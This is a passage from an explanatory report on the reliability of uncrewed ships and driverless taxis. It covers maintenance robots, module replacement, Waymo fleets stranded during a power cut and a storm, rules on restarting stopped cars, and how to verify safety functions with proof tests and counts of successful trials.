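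Over the winter, engineers made several changes there "to improve reliability and robustness". The log does not record what they changed or whether anything had broken. The ship was back on the water in February 2026, and by 27 March it was undergoing acceptance trials of improved navigation and machinery control software. In November, Seapower published *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a press release from Arc, an electric boat maker that will supply the ship's power management and electrical systems. The release describes planned features rather than test results: a "self-healing" direct-current system meant to recover from faults by itself, and remote starting of high-voltage equipment, which used to require a technician.

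Arc also states that the ship can stay at sea without people for up to 90 days, but DARPA's log gives up to a year. Neither explains the difference. DARPA planned a three-month demonstration in 2022, so Arc may be quoting the length of the trial rather than the design limit.

A five-day passage is useful evidence that the ship works, but weak evidence that it can last a year at sea. If failures that end the voyage occur at a constant rate, a ship that meets the 90 per cent target has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing five days, while a ship with only a 10 per cent chance of completing a year still has a 97 per cent chance. Even three months would be a weak test, because a ship with a 50 per cent chance of lasting a year would pass it 84 per cent of the time. A record of which machines failed along the way, and whether the failures shared a cause, would be more informative than the ship's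 arrival, but DARPA's log doesn't include one. DARPA intends to hand the ship over to the US Navy after the demonstration.

### Machines that do the crew's work

Many of the crew's physical tasks do not require a mobile robot. Roa proposes fixed equipment that samples the lubricating oil and changes it when necessary, greases the seal around the propeller shaft, and measures the insulation of electric motors so that a standby motor can take over before one burns out. When a diesel engine stops, dampers should close its air intake and exhaust to keep seawater from getting in and damaging it.

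He also wants the control system to alternate between duplicate machines so that they run for equal hours and neither wears out early. But identical machines would then reach the end of their lives at about the same time, which is acceptable if a mechanic replaces them in port but dangerous on a long voyage. For parts that wear out with age, designers might prefer to run one machine for many more hours than the other.

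Trials have automated part of the work of refuelling uncrewed vessels. Roa expected that uncrewed naval ships would probably still have people aboard for refuelling. In a trial reported in December 2024, a refuelling probe connected to an uncrewed vessel without help from people on the receiving side. *Defiant* repeated this at sea in September 2025. The supply ship passed across a line and then the probe, which connected, and pumped water in place of fuel. People on the supply ship still handled the equipment at their end, so the trial removed only the work that would have required people on *Defiant*.

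Repairs are harder because the robot has to deal with parts in an unknown condition. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a remotely controlled telescopic device retrieved about 0.7 grams of melted fuel from a damaged reactor in November 2024 and about 0.2 grams more in April 2025. The reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of it. The device could go where people could not, but it depended on people nearby for repairs. Two of its cameras had failed in September 2024, probably because of radiation, and the work stopped for about six weeks while people replaced them.

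Mitchell (2024), in *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleets for Scalable Resilient Cyber Physical Systems*, describes a similar dependence on people across the energy industry, where offshore and nuclear operators were using individual robots in short, controlled trials attended by a team of engineers. Mitchell argues that using robots this way did not make large sites more productive. He proposes mixed fleets in which robots help each other when one runs into trouble. The software connecting them can exchange data with up to 1,800 robots, sensors and other equipment. The fleet still reports to a person, so it reduces the number of people needed on site without replacing their judgement.

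Robots also bring new hazards. One arises before the repair starts, because the equipment may still contain energy in the form of voltage, pressure or heat. Chapter 15 of the MASS Code covers maintenance. IMO states there that systems should be capable of safe isolation, which someone or something must verify before the work begins, and of a safe restart that allows time for rebooting or reconfiguring. For a robot that replaces a failed pump, this could mean:

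1. The control system starts the standby pump and confirms that water is flowing.
2. It disconnects the failed pump from the power supply and closes the valves on both sides.
3. Separate instruments confirm that there is no voltage, that the pressure has fallen to zero and that the shaft is still.
4. The control system blocks all start commands for that pump while the robot works.
5. A camera confirms that the robot and its tools are clear. The valves open, and the new pump runs on trial before it becomes the standby.

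An electric shock may be less serious for a robot than for a mechanic, but a short circuit can still start a fire, and an open pipe can flood the room if a valve leaks. If the robot breaks down during the repair, the isolation has to stay in place until the next port, leaving the ship without its spare. If a robot takes forty hours over a repair that an engineer would finish in eight, the ship is also about five times as likely to lose its remaining pump during the repair. The code calls for an alert when equipment failure significantly increases the risk, for example through a loss of redundancy, but in mid-ocean the remote operator can do little except change the route.

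A robot can also damage the equipment it services. Suppose three of 100 healthy-looking pumps will fail before the next port call. A robot that overhauls all 100 and damages one in twenty prevents three failures but causes five. If vibration sensors narrow the work to ten pumps, including those three, the robot still prevents three failures and causes only 0.5 on average. A robot with an ordinary error rate is therefore useful for repairing equipment that has broken or shows symptoms, but it may do harm if it follows a maintenance schedule written for skilled mechanics.

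Finally, robots need maintenance themselves. *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots* (Shi, 2021) suggests teams of robots that diagnose each other's faults and exchange broken modules. These teams are intended for places such as nuclear disposal sites, where contaminated robots cannot easily leave for repair. In principle, mutual repair can keep a team working much longer. If each of two robots breaks down once in 1,000 hours and the other repairs it in eight, it takes about seven years on average until both are out of action at once, compared with two months without repairs.

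But the robots would carry out about 128 repairs in those seven years, each using up a spare module. If one repair in twenty failed permanently, the pair would last only about a year. A self-maintaining team therefore needs a large store of parts and very reliable repairs, and it still cannot deal with a design fault that affects every robot.

### Replacing whole modules

Replacing a complete unit is simpler than repairing it, because whoever does the job only has to undo a few standard connections and does not have to find the broken part. The International Space Station uses this method for much of its outside equipment. In 2011, controllers on the ground used the station's two-armed robot, Dextre, to replace a faulty circuit-breaker box while the crew slept. Engineers had given the box fixtures that a robot could grip, whereas the equipment in most engine rooms is laid out for people to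 work on by hand.

*Defiant*'s main components are also modular. DARPA wants ordinary yacht yards to be able to repair the ship with their existing equipment, so it can return to sea quickly. This addresses the shortage of port time that Eriksen found. If swapping modules moved 40 per cent of a tanker's maintenance to a workshop ashore, the number of people needed aboard in port would fall from 10.8 to about 6.5. The workshop would still have to do that work, and the owner would have to keep spare modules within reach of every port the ship uses. Each module also adds pipe joints and plugs that can leak or come loose at sea.

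Sometimes a working module can be attached without removing the old one. In February 2020 a service spacecraft, MEV-1, docked with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite that was running out of fuel. It gripped the satellite's engine nozzle, which was not designed for docking, and took over steering and propulsion. This kept the satellite in service for five more years, until MEV-1 took it to a disposal orbit and undocked in April 2025. The approach worked because the rest of the satellite still worked, whereas repairing a failed transmitter would have required access to the satellite's interior.

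Microsoft tried the opposite approach by making a whole data centre the replaceable unit. In 2018 the company sank a sealed steel cylinder of servers, filled with dry nitrogen, off Orkney in Scotland and left it for two years with no way to repair anything inside. Six of the 855 servers failed, or 0.7 per cent. In a comparison group on land, 8 of 135 failed, or 5.9 per cent. The failure rate on land was about eight times as high, though with so few failures the true ratio could be from about 3 to 30.

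Microsoft's engineers suspected that the underwater servers had benefited because nitrogen corroded them less than oxygen would have, and because nobody was around to bump into them. The experiment could not separate these explanations because the servers had both advantages. If nitrogen was the main reason, an operator could get much of the benefit in a sealed, nitrogen-filled room on land. Microsoft has since ended the project.

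The result is more encouraging for electronics than for ships. Eriksen obtained figures from one company on why 29 of its vessels had been out of service. Planned maintenance and random failures accounted for 80 per cent of the lost time. The categories that could involve crew mistakes took up only 0.2 per cent of total operating time, so removing the crew would have prevented few interruptions. Salt water, vibration and moving parts wear out a ship's machinery even if nobody touches it. A ship also cannot steer if it loses its only rudder, whereas a data centre that loses six of its interchangeable servers keeps more than 99 per cent of its capacity.

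## Staying in the safe state and returning to service

A machine that has reached its safe state may have to stay there for hours, waiting for a repair, better conditions or help. Meanwhile, its supplies run down and its surroundings change. Before it leaves, a person or an automated system has to confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Engineers on Earth do this for a spacecraft in safe mode, usually with plenty of time. There is much less time when a car has stopped in a traffic lane. Most of the practical experience with these problems comes from driverless taxis that got stuck on public roads.

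### Stranded on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge blocked roads through the Presidio, a San Francisco park at the bridge's southern end. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo driverless taxis were stranded. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, put the number at around a dozen, but KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported more than 30 in the display's only parking area. According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), Waymo said the congestion caused some cars to run out of battery power. Tow trucks had to remove some of the stranded cars.

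Many of these cars were probably just stuck in traffic and had not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre. But a car waiting on the shoulder after such a manoeuvre drains its battery in the same way, because its computers, sensors and radio keep running. Suppose they draw 3 kilowatts, and the car has 18 kilowatt-hours left, of which it needs 3 to reach its depot. It can then wait for

(18 − 3) / 3 = 5 hours.

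After that the car can no longer get back by itself, and an hour later it cannot move out of the way of a fire engine. Switching off the laser scanners and most of the computing might cut power consumption to half a kilowatt and extend the wait to 30 hours. But the car could then no longer monitor the traffic around it or show a remote operator much of the scene, and passengers may need the air conditioning.

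The risk of a collision also changes during the wait. The earlier comparison of a lane stop with a shoulder stop multiplied a constant risk per minute by the waiting time. If the risk *r*(*t*) varies, the total is its integral over the wait. Suppose a shoulder carries a risk of 1 in a million per minute in daylight and ten times as much in darkness and rain. A car that waits there for an hour in each condition accumulates a risk of 60 + 600 = 660 in a million. If the car could instead move at dusk to a lit parking area where it was safe, and the move carried a one-off risk of 100 in a million, the total would be 60 + 100 = 160 in a million.

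Bad weather can make it harder for a stopped car to leave and riskier for it to stay. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A car that stops at the edge of a flood during a storm may be standing in deep water an hour later.

### Why the cause of the stop matters

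Kröger and Brettin found that existing rules and standards cover in detail how an automated car should stop but barely cover what happens next. They list 27 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, 17 of which are driving failures within the operating domain. They do not claim that the list is complete, and some entries overlap. For example, they class poor road markings as a failure within the domain but incorrect markings as a limit of the domain.

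The list is still useful because the cause largely determines how the car can leave the safe state. The table gives five of the causes, an example of how each might end, and the evidence that would confirm it.

| Cause of the stop | How it might end | Evidence that it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Dead spot in radio coverage | The signal returns | A stable link for several minutes |
| Local fog | The fog clears | Sensors detect known landmarks at full range |
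| Object on the road | Someone removes it | Camera and laser scanner both find the lane clear |
| Failure of the internal power supply | A technician repairs it | The supply passes a test under load |
| Combination of events that nobody foresaw | Unknown | No prepared test, so a person has to judge |

Kröger and Brettin examined what follows a stop by drawing up scenario trees for five causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. Each tree starts with one cause and branches on a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a backup is working, with each combination of answers leading to an end state. The participants had to make many assumptions to keep the number of branches manageable.

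In most cases, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have broken traffic rules or exceeded its own design limits by continuing to drive, so the researchers asked whether such cars need continuous monitoring from outside. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with part of its driving system defective. The trees also revealed smaller problems, such as an occupant switching off the automated mode by accidentally touching the controls.

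The answers have no probabilities attached, so a branch that occurs in one stop out of a million looks as important as one that occurs every day. The trees are good for finding situations the rules have missed, but they cannot show how often a car would need help.

### Staying, limping or rejoining traffic

Kröger and Brettin also discuss what a remote operator should do about a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. An example would be a car with two power supplies, one of which has failed.

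1. Did a fault cause the stop? Here it did. If the car had instead reached a limit of its operating domain, or met something unexpected, the operator would urgently check whether the trip could continue.
2. Can the car still steer and brake on the remaining supply? If not, it stays in the lane until a recovery crew arrives.
3. Is limping to the shoulder less risky than staying? The link might fail on the way, the car might swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect it to stay still might be confused when it moves.
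4. Is the risk on the shoulder acceptable? If so, the car waits there for a technician. If not, the operator compares staying with limping to the next exit or parking area.
5. Has the cause gone? If so, the car may be able to rejoin the traffic, but accelerating from a standstill into fast traffic can be more dangerous than waiting.

The third question depends partly on how likely the car is to get stuck halfway. In the earlier invented example, the collision risk was 30 in 100,000 for waiting 30 minutes in the lane and 5 in 100,000 for limping to the shoulder. Suppose a car stuck across two lanes is three times as likely to be hit per minute as one stopped in a single lane. Limping then carries a total risk of 5 + 90*p* in 100,000, where *p* is the chance of getting stuck. This is lower than the risk of waiting if *p* is below about 28 per cent, so when help is half an hour away, limping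 can be worth trying even if it is fairly unreliable.

Waymo has a tool for this situation, which it described in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A specially trained operator can prompt a stopped car to creep from the lane next to the shoulder onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with fixed steering angles. At that speed, a 25-metre path takes nearly half a minute. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote the letter, so it had no experience of how other drivers react.

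The operator may find that both leaving the car where it stopped and moving it carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin point out that this could also create legal problems, and suggest restricting the operating domain to places where the car can reach an acceptable stop. This would prevent some of these dilemmas, but it could rule out long bridges and tunnels with no shoulder. They also suggest letting the car drive somewhat further before it stops, which only works if the fault leaves enough time.

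They call it paradoxical that a person must make the hardest decisions for a technology meant to eliminate human error. That person may have to understand the scene quickly after a long, monotonous period, perhaps while helping several cars. The information also comes mostly from the car, which may have stopped because of a problem with its sensors.

Kröger and Brettin think that better automated systems could check their own condition and work out how to start driving again after a stop, which could eventually make outside help unnecessary. For now, they consider both remote help and people who can go to the car indispensable. This conclusion rests on expert judgement about privately owned cars, not on records of actual stops. It is still plausible, because a failed power supply needs a repair wherever the car has stopped.

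### Who may restart the car

Under the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause "is no longer present". The car's self-checks, an onboard or remote operator, or both can confirm this. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, is stricter. Kröger and Brettin report that it always requires human interaction with the system to resume operation.

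The case for accepting a car's self-checks is strongest when the cause of the stop is temporary and easy to measure. If a car stopped because it lost its link, a remote operator cannot approve a restart until the link returns, and by then the cause is gone. Requiring approval also leaves cars stopped in the road whenever operators are busy. A dirty lens that causes errors in the software can also mislead a remote operator who relies on the car's cameras.

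The main argument for requiring a person is that a self-check covers only what its designers anticipated. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had no hardware failure for a self-check to find. Someone looking at the camera image might have noticed the pedestrian's legs. A person can also ask the passengers what happened, or recognize that a car has stopped at the same place for the third time.

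Remote operators can also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator.

A human operator prevents more wrong restarts if they have information independent of the car's software. Suppose that in one stop out of 100 the cause is still present when the car is ready to leave, and that self-checks detect 95 per cent of these cases. Without an operator, about one restart in 2,000 then takes place with the cause still present. An operator with independent information who catches 80 per cent of these errors reduces the rate to one in 10,000. An operator who sees only a summary from the same software and catches 10 per cent reduces it to about one in 2,200. A rule that requires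 an operator's approval, but not independent information, would therefore achieve little.

A sensible compromise would be to accept self-checks for a short list of temporary causes and require a person's approval after collisions, hardware faults and anything unexplained. The self-checks would need a margin, because a car that stops when fog reduces visibility below 80 metres and restarts at 81 may stop again almost immediately. Designers could require visibility of 120 metres for five minutes before a restart, and a person's approval after a second stop.

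Neither rule deals properly with a car that is still partly broken. Read literally, the EU wording would keep the car with one failed power supply in its motorway lane, because the cause of the stop is still present. Kröger and Brettin found no provisions for removing a defective car or for continuing with reduced performance. German and Swiss rules are more specific about the operator's role, which is to check and approve the manoeuvres the car proposes. In Germany, the operator must also suggest an alternative if the stationary car requests one. In Switzerland, if the automated system cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may move it.

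### When a whole fleet needs help at once

A rule that requires human approval also requires enough people. If *N* cars each need *s* minutes of help once every *T* minutes, the average number of operators busy is

*N* × *s* / *T*.

A thousand cars that each request one minute of help every two hours keep about 8 operators busy on average (1,000 × 1 / 120). Requests arrive irregularly, so the company might employ 16 operators per shift, who would seldom all be busy. If all the cars request one minute of help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 100 operators to keep up (1,000 × 1 / 10).

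With only 16, about 840 cars are still waiting after those ten minutes, and the last one waits another 52. The average wait is 26 minutes, even though each car needs only one minute of attention. This also assumes the cars do not get in each other's way and none needs help twice.

Averages normally work well because the cars' problems are mostly independent. A power cut, a storm or a faulty software update causes problems in many cars at once, just as a common cause disables redundant pumps together. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' usual load, because all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose how often their operators step in.

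### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a remote operator first. So many cars made this request that a backlog built up, and some stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

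Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. There were no notable problems in the first hours. The number of requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Sunset was just before 5 pm, which may have made the unlit junctions harder to interpret, though Waymo doesn't mention this.

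By the load formula, if 829 cars each needed one minute of help within ten minutes, they would have kept 83 operators busy. Waymo's letter to Markey says it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars in February 2026, and each could answer only the kinds of request they were certified for. If the number was similar in December, the operators on duty could not have kept up, even if all of them had helped.

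But with one request per car, 70 operators would have cleared the queue in about 12 minutes. The trouble lasted much longer, probably because the cars kept coming to more dark traffic lights. They crossed more than 7,000 that day. If each crossing had needed a minute of help, operators would have had 117 hours of work. That would have required 11 operators if the work was spread evenly over the eleven hours, or 117 if it all came within one hour. Waymo hasn't published how many requests there were or how long each took, so the outage supports the general argument about simultaneous requests but doesn't confirm the figures.

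Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, an average of almost two for each of the 829 cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars. The Voice of San Francisco noted that some cars stopped more than once, and Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

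More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which matches the 63 manual retrievals SFCTA reports. A small share of failures can still do serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

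City dispatchers trying to clear the streets also had to wait. They called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. From July 2026, a state law requires companies to connect emergency workers with a person within 30 seconds, KQED reports. To meet that limit in a crisis, the hotline needs staff who don't also handle requests from the cars, because one event can overload both services.

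Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The staffing and the late suspension support his view. But the software also contributed, because it made the cars wait for confirmation however long the queue was. After waiting two minutes at a junction, a car could have treated the light as a four-way stop, or turned off towards a parking place if its sensors showed that the way was clear.

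### Orders for the whole fleet

Hiring enough operators for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and most would have nothing to do the rest of the time. Reducing the number of separate decisions is cheaper. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation, which could replace hundreds of one-minute checks with one decision.

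The order would also spread a mistake to hundreds of cars. If someone marks too large an area, a car whose cameras fail to recognize a working signal may assume the signal is dark and proceed without asking. The order should therefore expire after a set time, and a car should ignore it when its sensors detect a working light.

Some jams also need a plan for the order in which cars move. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who helps the third car in a line achieves nothing until the first two have moved. The centre warned that planning this order is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

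The strandings of July 2026 came after Waymo's changes, but a remedy for dark traffic lights was of little use amid crowds and closed roads. Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen operators cannot free 100 cars at once. More operators would solve only the second problem. A car that has lost communications must be allowed to leave on its own when that is safe, or a crew must be able to reach it on foot.

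The fleet has also grown. Rivers (2026) reports 4,488 cars in November 2026 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. If each car needed one minute of help every two hours, the fleet would keep about 37 operators busy, but it would need nearly 450 if every car needed its minute of help within the same ten minutes.

Keeping cars off the road before trouble starts avoids the queue. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 am during the November storm. At least two cars still got stuck, but recovering two cars is much easier than recovering several hundred.

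During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off. It had started recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. A depot without electricity can store cars but cannot charge them, so a company that relies on recalling its fleet needs backup power there or a second depot outside the affected area.

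## Verifying safety functions over the system's life

A ship's fire valve or a car's fallback computer may have to work only once, years after an engineer last examined it. The owner needs evidence that it works when the ship or car enters service, and new evidence as the hardware ages and the software changes.

### Proof tests for idle equipment

A seized shutdown valve goes unnoticed until the next proof test or emergency. Let λ be the rate at which such dangerous hidden faults occur and *T* the time between proof tests. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the valve has already failed is about λ*t*. Averaging this over the interval gives the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the valve does not work at a random moment when the machine needs it:

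(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2.

The formula is for a single valve with a small λ*T*. It assumes that each test finds every fault and that someone repairs the valve at once.

If a valve's failure rate λ is one per million hours, testing it yearly gives an average failure probability of 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, and testing it every five years gives 0.022. The standard IEC 61508, which the IMO cites in its code for autonomous ships, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels. Level 2 covers average failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, and level 1 covers those from 0.01 to 0.1. Testing the valve every five years instead of yearly therefore lowers it from level 2 to level 1.

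An unattended machine can do some of the testing itself. If an automatic test every *T*ₐ hours finds a share *c* of the faults, and a full test every *T* hours finds the rest, the average is

λ(*cT*ₐ + (1 − *c*)*T*) / 2.

| Testing | Average probability of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.0044 | 2 |
| Full test every five years | 0.022 | 1 |
| Full test every five years and a monthly automatic test that finds 60% of faults | 0.009 | 2 |
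| Yearly test that finds 90% of faults, with a new valve after 20 years | 0.013 | 1 |

With the monthly test, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 40 per cent of faults that the test cannot find. Testing every week would therefore change almost nothing, whereas a test that found 80 per cent of the faults would cut the figure to 0.0047. The valve is also only just inside level 2, and few engineers know *c* precisely enough to tell 50 per cent from 60 per cent. If the automatic test finds only half the faults, the figure is 0.011 and the valve is back at level 1.

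In the last row of the table, the faults that the yearly test misses can stay hidden until someone replaces the valve, and they contribute more than twice as much as all the others. The rate λ also tends to rise as seals harden and metal corrodes, so a test interval that suits a new ship may be too long for an old one.

The reliability and maintenance chapters of IMO's code set no failure probability or test interval. Surveyors should visit every year, and their work includes testing the ship's autonomous functions and inspecting its operating records. But the code lets a ship keep its electronic data for as little as 30 days, so if the ship tests itself monthly, a surveyor might find only the latest of the year's twelve results. Designers should make the system keep these results at least until the next survey.

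### What automatic tests miss

Automatic tests tend to check what the machine can check without interrupting its work. A control system can move a shutdown valve a tenth of the way and back while the fluid keeps flowing. This reveals a seized valve, but not a worn seat that leaks when the valve is closed, or a spring too weak to close it against full pressure. A test signal sent to a smoke detector's electronics does not reveal that someone has painted over its opening.

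Testing the parts separately can also miss a wrong response to a correctly detected hazard. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an empty Waymo car that detected a flooded stretch of road in April 2026 but only slowed down and carried on, a failure that a test of water detection alone would have missed. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that on faster roads these cars might slow for standing water without fully stopping.

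Some equipment, such as a parachute cutter or the explosives that break up a rocket, works only once. Engineers test samples from the same batch and have to assume that the rest will behave the same way. They also have to test the final effect, because a test of the detonators alone would not have revealed why Starship flew on after its destruct command.

### When the test does harm

A valve is often out of action while someone tests it. If each test takes τ hours, the valve is unavailable for an average share of the time of about

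λ*T*/2 + τ/*T*,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2τ/λ). For the valve above and a two-hour test, the best interval is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. Testing more often than that makes the protection worse.

Tests can also leave equipment disabled. If one test in 200 does this and nobody notices until the next test, the probability of failure rises by 0.005, however often the tests take place. With yearly tests, that is more than the hidden faults contribute. When the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, probably because workers had left them shut after a test two days earlier. The operators took eight minutes to notice. A machine that tests itself should therefore confirm afterward, with a separate position sensor, that every valve has returned to its correct position.

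Testing a safety function occasionally causes an accident. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. On a crewless ship, stopping the only running generator is the most realistic test of the standby generator, but it can cause a blackout. The operator should run this test in port, or in calm weather far from any coast.

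### How many successes are enough

Failure rates for valves come from records of many similar valves. A new fallback system has no such records, so its makers have to test it and count the results. If it fails with probability *p* each time the machine needs it, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than some limit, the makers need a run so long that a worse system would achieve it less than 5 per cent of the time:

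(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing that a safety function fails no more than once per 1,000 demands on average takes about 3,000 successes in a row. With one failure along the way, the total rises to about 4,700. If the engineers then correct the fault that caused it, they have a different system and, strictly, have to start counting again.

Real emergencies are too rare to verify the fallback on a single car. If a car needs its fallback twice a year, it would take 1,500 years to collect 3,000 demands, although a thousand cars would take only 18 months. Even a large fleet is too small to verify stricter limits this way. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) cite the usual aviation limit for catastrophic failures, less than one in a billion flight hours, and ask how anyone could prove that a system meets it. To show this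 from flight records, a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years without such a failure.

One reply is that engineers don't start from complete ignorance. Suppose a thorough analysis has left them 90 per cent sure that a fallback is sound and fails once in 10,000 demands. The other 10 per cent is the chance that it has a design flaw and fails once in 100. After 300 successful tests, the chance of the flaw falls to about 0.6 per cent, so a tenth of the 3,000 tests already provides a lot of reassurance.

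This works well for crude flaws but not for subtle ones. If the flaw causes only one failure in 1,000 demands, the same 300 successes reduce its probability from 10 to about 8 per cent. The initial 90 per cent confidence that there was no flaw also came from the engineers' own judgement, and a team that has overlooked a flaw is likely to be too confident. A sceptical regulator can accept their analysis as evidence but should check how the result changes if the initial confidence is lower.

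Designers can also use two independent systems and test each one separately. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. Showing that combined rate directly would take three million tests, but showing each system's rate takes only 3,000. Establishing that the systems are independent is harder. If 1 per cent of each system's failures also disable the other, both fail about once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often, and 3,000 tests would almost certainly not reveal the difference.

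### Simulation, fault injection and fleet data

A simulator can run 3,000 emergency stops overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous on a real road, but it repeats its errors in every run. If it misrepresents one real situation in 100, for example because it doesn't model wet leaves, a million simulated successes cannot show that the fallback fails less than once in 100 real demands. Fisher and colleagues call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. They still consider extensive simulation vital because physical tests are difficult and expensive. Real tests are then most useful for checking the simulator where it is most likely to be wrong.

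Fisher and colleagues also recommend model checking, in which software works through every possible state of a mathematical model of the machine. They propose a model in which any subsystem can fail at any time. Because the check covers every state, its result does not depend on a sample and can support stronger claims than counting successes. The result still applies only to the model, and they acknowledge that a finite model of the real world is likely to be wrong in some respect.

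In fault injection, engineers deliberately disable a component and check whether the machine detects the fault and responds correctly. This gives an estimate of coverage, the share of faults the machine handles correctly. If the machine handles 990 of 1,000 injected faults, its coverage probably lies between 0.982 and 0.995. This means it probably mishandles between 0.5% and 1.8% of faults, and the higher rate is almost four times the lower.

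The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault the engineers inject. Still, by working through a systematic list, engineers can find faults that nobody thought of in a meeting. On the driverless train in Yokohama, cutting each of the two direction wires in turn and then commanding each direction would have revealed the danger its designers had overlooked.

Fleet data cover situations that engineers would not think to inject in tests, but two successes in the same event may provide little more evidence than one. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut, all in one city on one day and with the same software. The crossings are good evidence of how the cars handle dark lights in San Francisco, but much weaker evidence for other conditions, such as a blackout during a snowstorm.

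A system can also have a good overall record while performing one safety function badly. According to Rivers, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. That figure may well be right, but closed freeway lanes are such a small part of the cars' driving that handling them badly could have little effect on it. To assess how well the cars handle closed lanes, an operator needs to record both how often they encounter one and how often they enter one.

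### Approving each change

After an update, a repair or a period of learning, the machine is no longer quite the same as when it passed its tests. Wear also changes it, but more slowly. A regulator could address this by re-examining the machine after each change.

IMO takes this approach for large changes. Surveyors should examine a ship again after major repairs or modifications to its autonomous functions, which may include software updates that affect compatibility, security or stability. Any change of hardware, software or management should also lead to a review of the concept of operations, a document that describes what the ship does and how people control it. If that document changes, the basis of the approval changes too, and the affected part of the risk assessment must be redone. The code gives the example of a remote centre that is approved to control one ship and takes on a second.

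New collision-avoidance software could change how a ship behaves without changing its concept of operations. The national authority's definition of a major change then largely determines whether the ship needs a new assessment. A series of small updates might never meet that definition, even if together they replace most of the program.

California's rules for driverless taxis also involve repeated approvals. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked the state's utilities commission to approve a revised passenger safety plan. As part of the same expansion, the motor vehicle department had already approved a larger operating domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025.

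Authorities can also judge the same repair differently. A California State Assembly document describes a Pony.ai car that hit barriers after a series of errors switched off its driving system. NHTSA accepted the company's correction of the code as sufficient. California reinstated the permit but required a safety driver, which was a sensible precaution because correcting the code gives little evidence about what else could switch the system off.

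While machines wait for re-approval, they either stand idle or operate with a known defect. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company finished updating the cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. If it had needed approval first, the cars would have gone without the correction for at least those 13 days.

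But a quick fix may not work. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed. A regulator could let urgent fixes go out at once and review them within a few weeks, using results from the road. Until the review is complete, the cars could avoid the situation that caused the problem.

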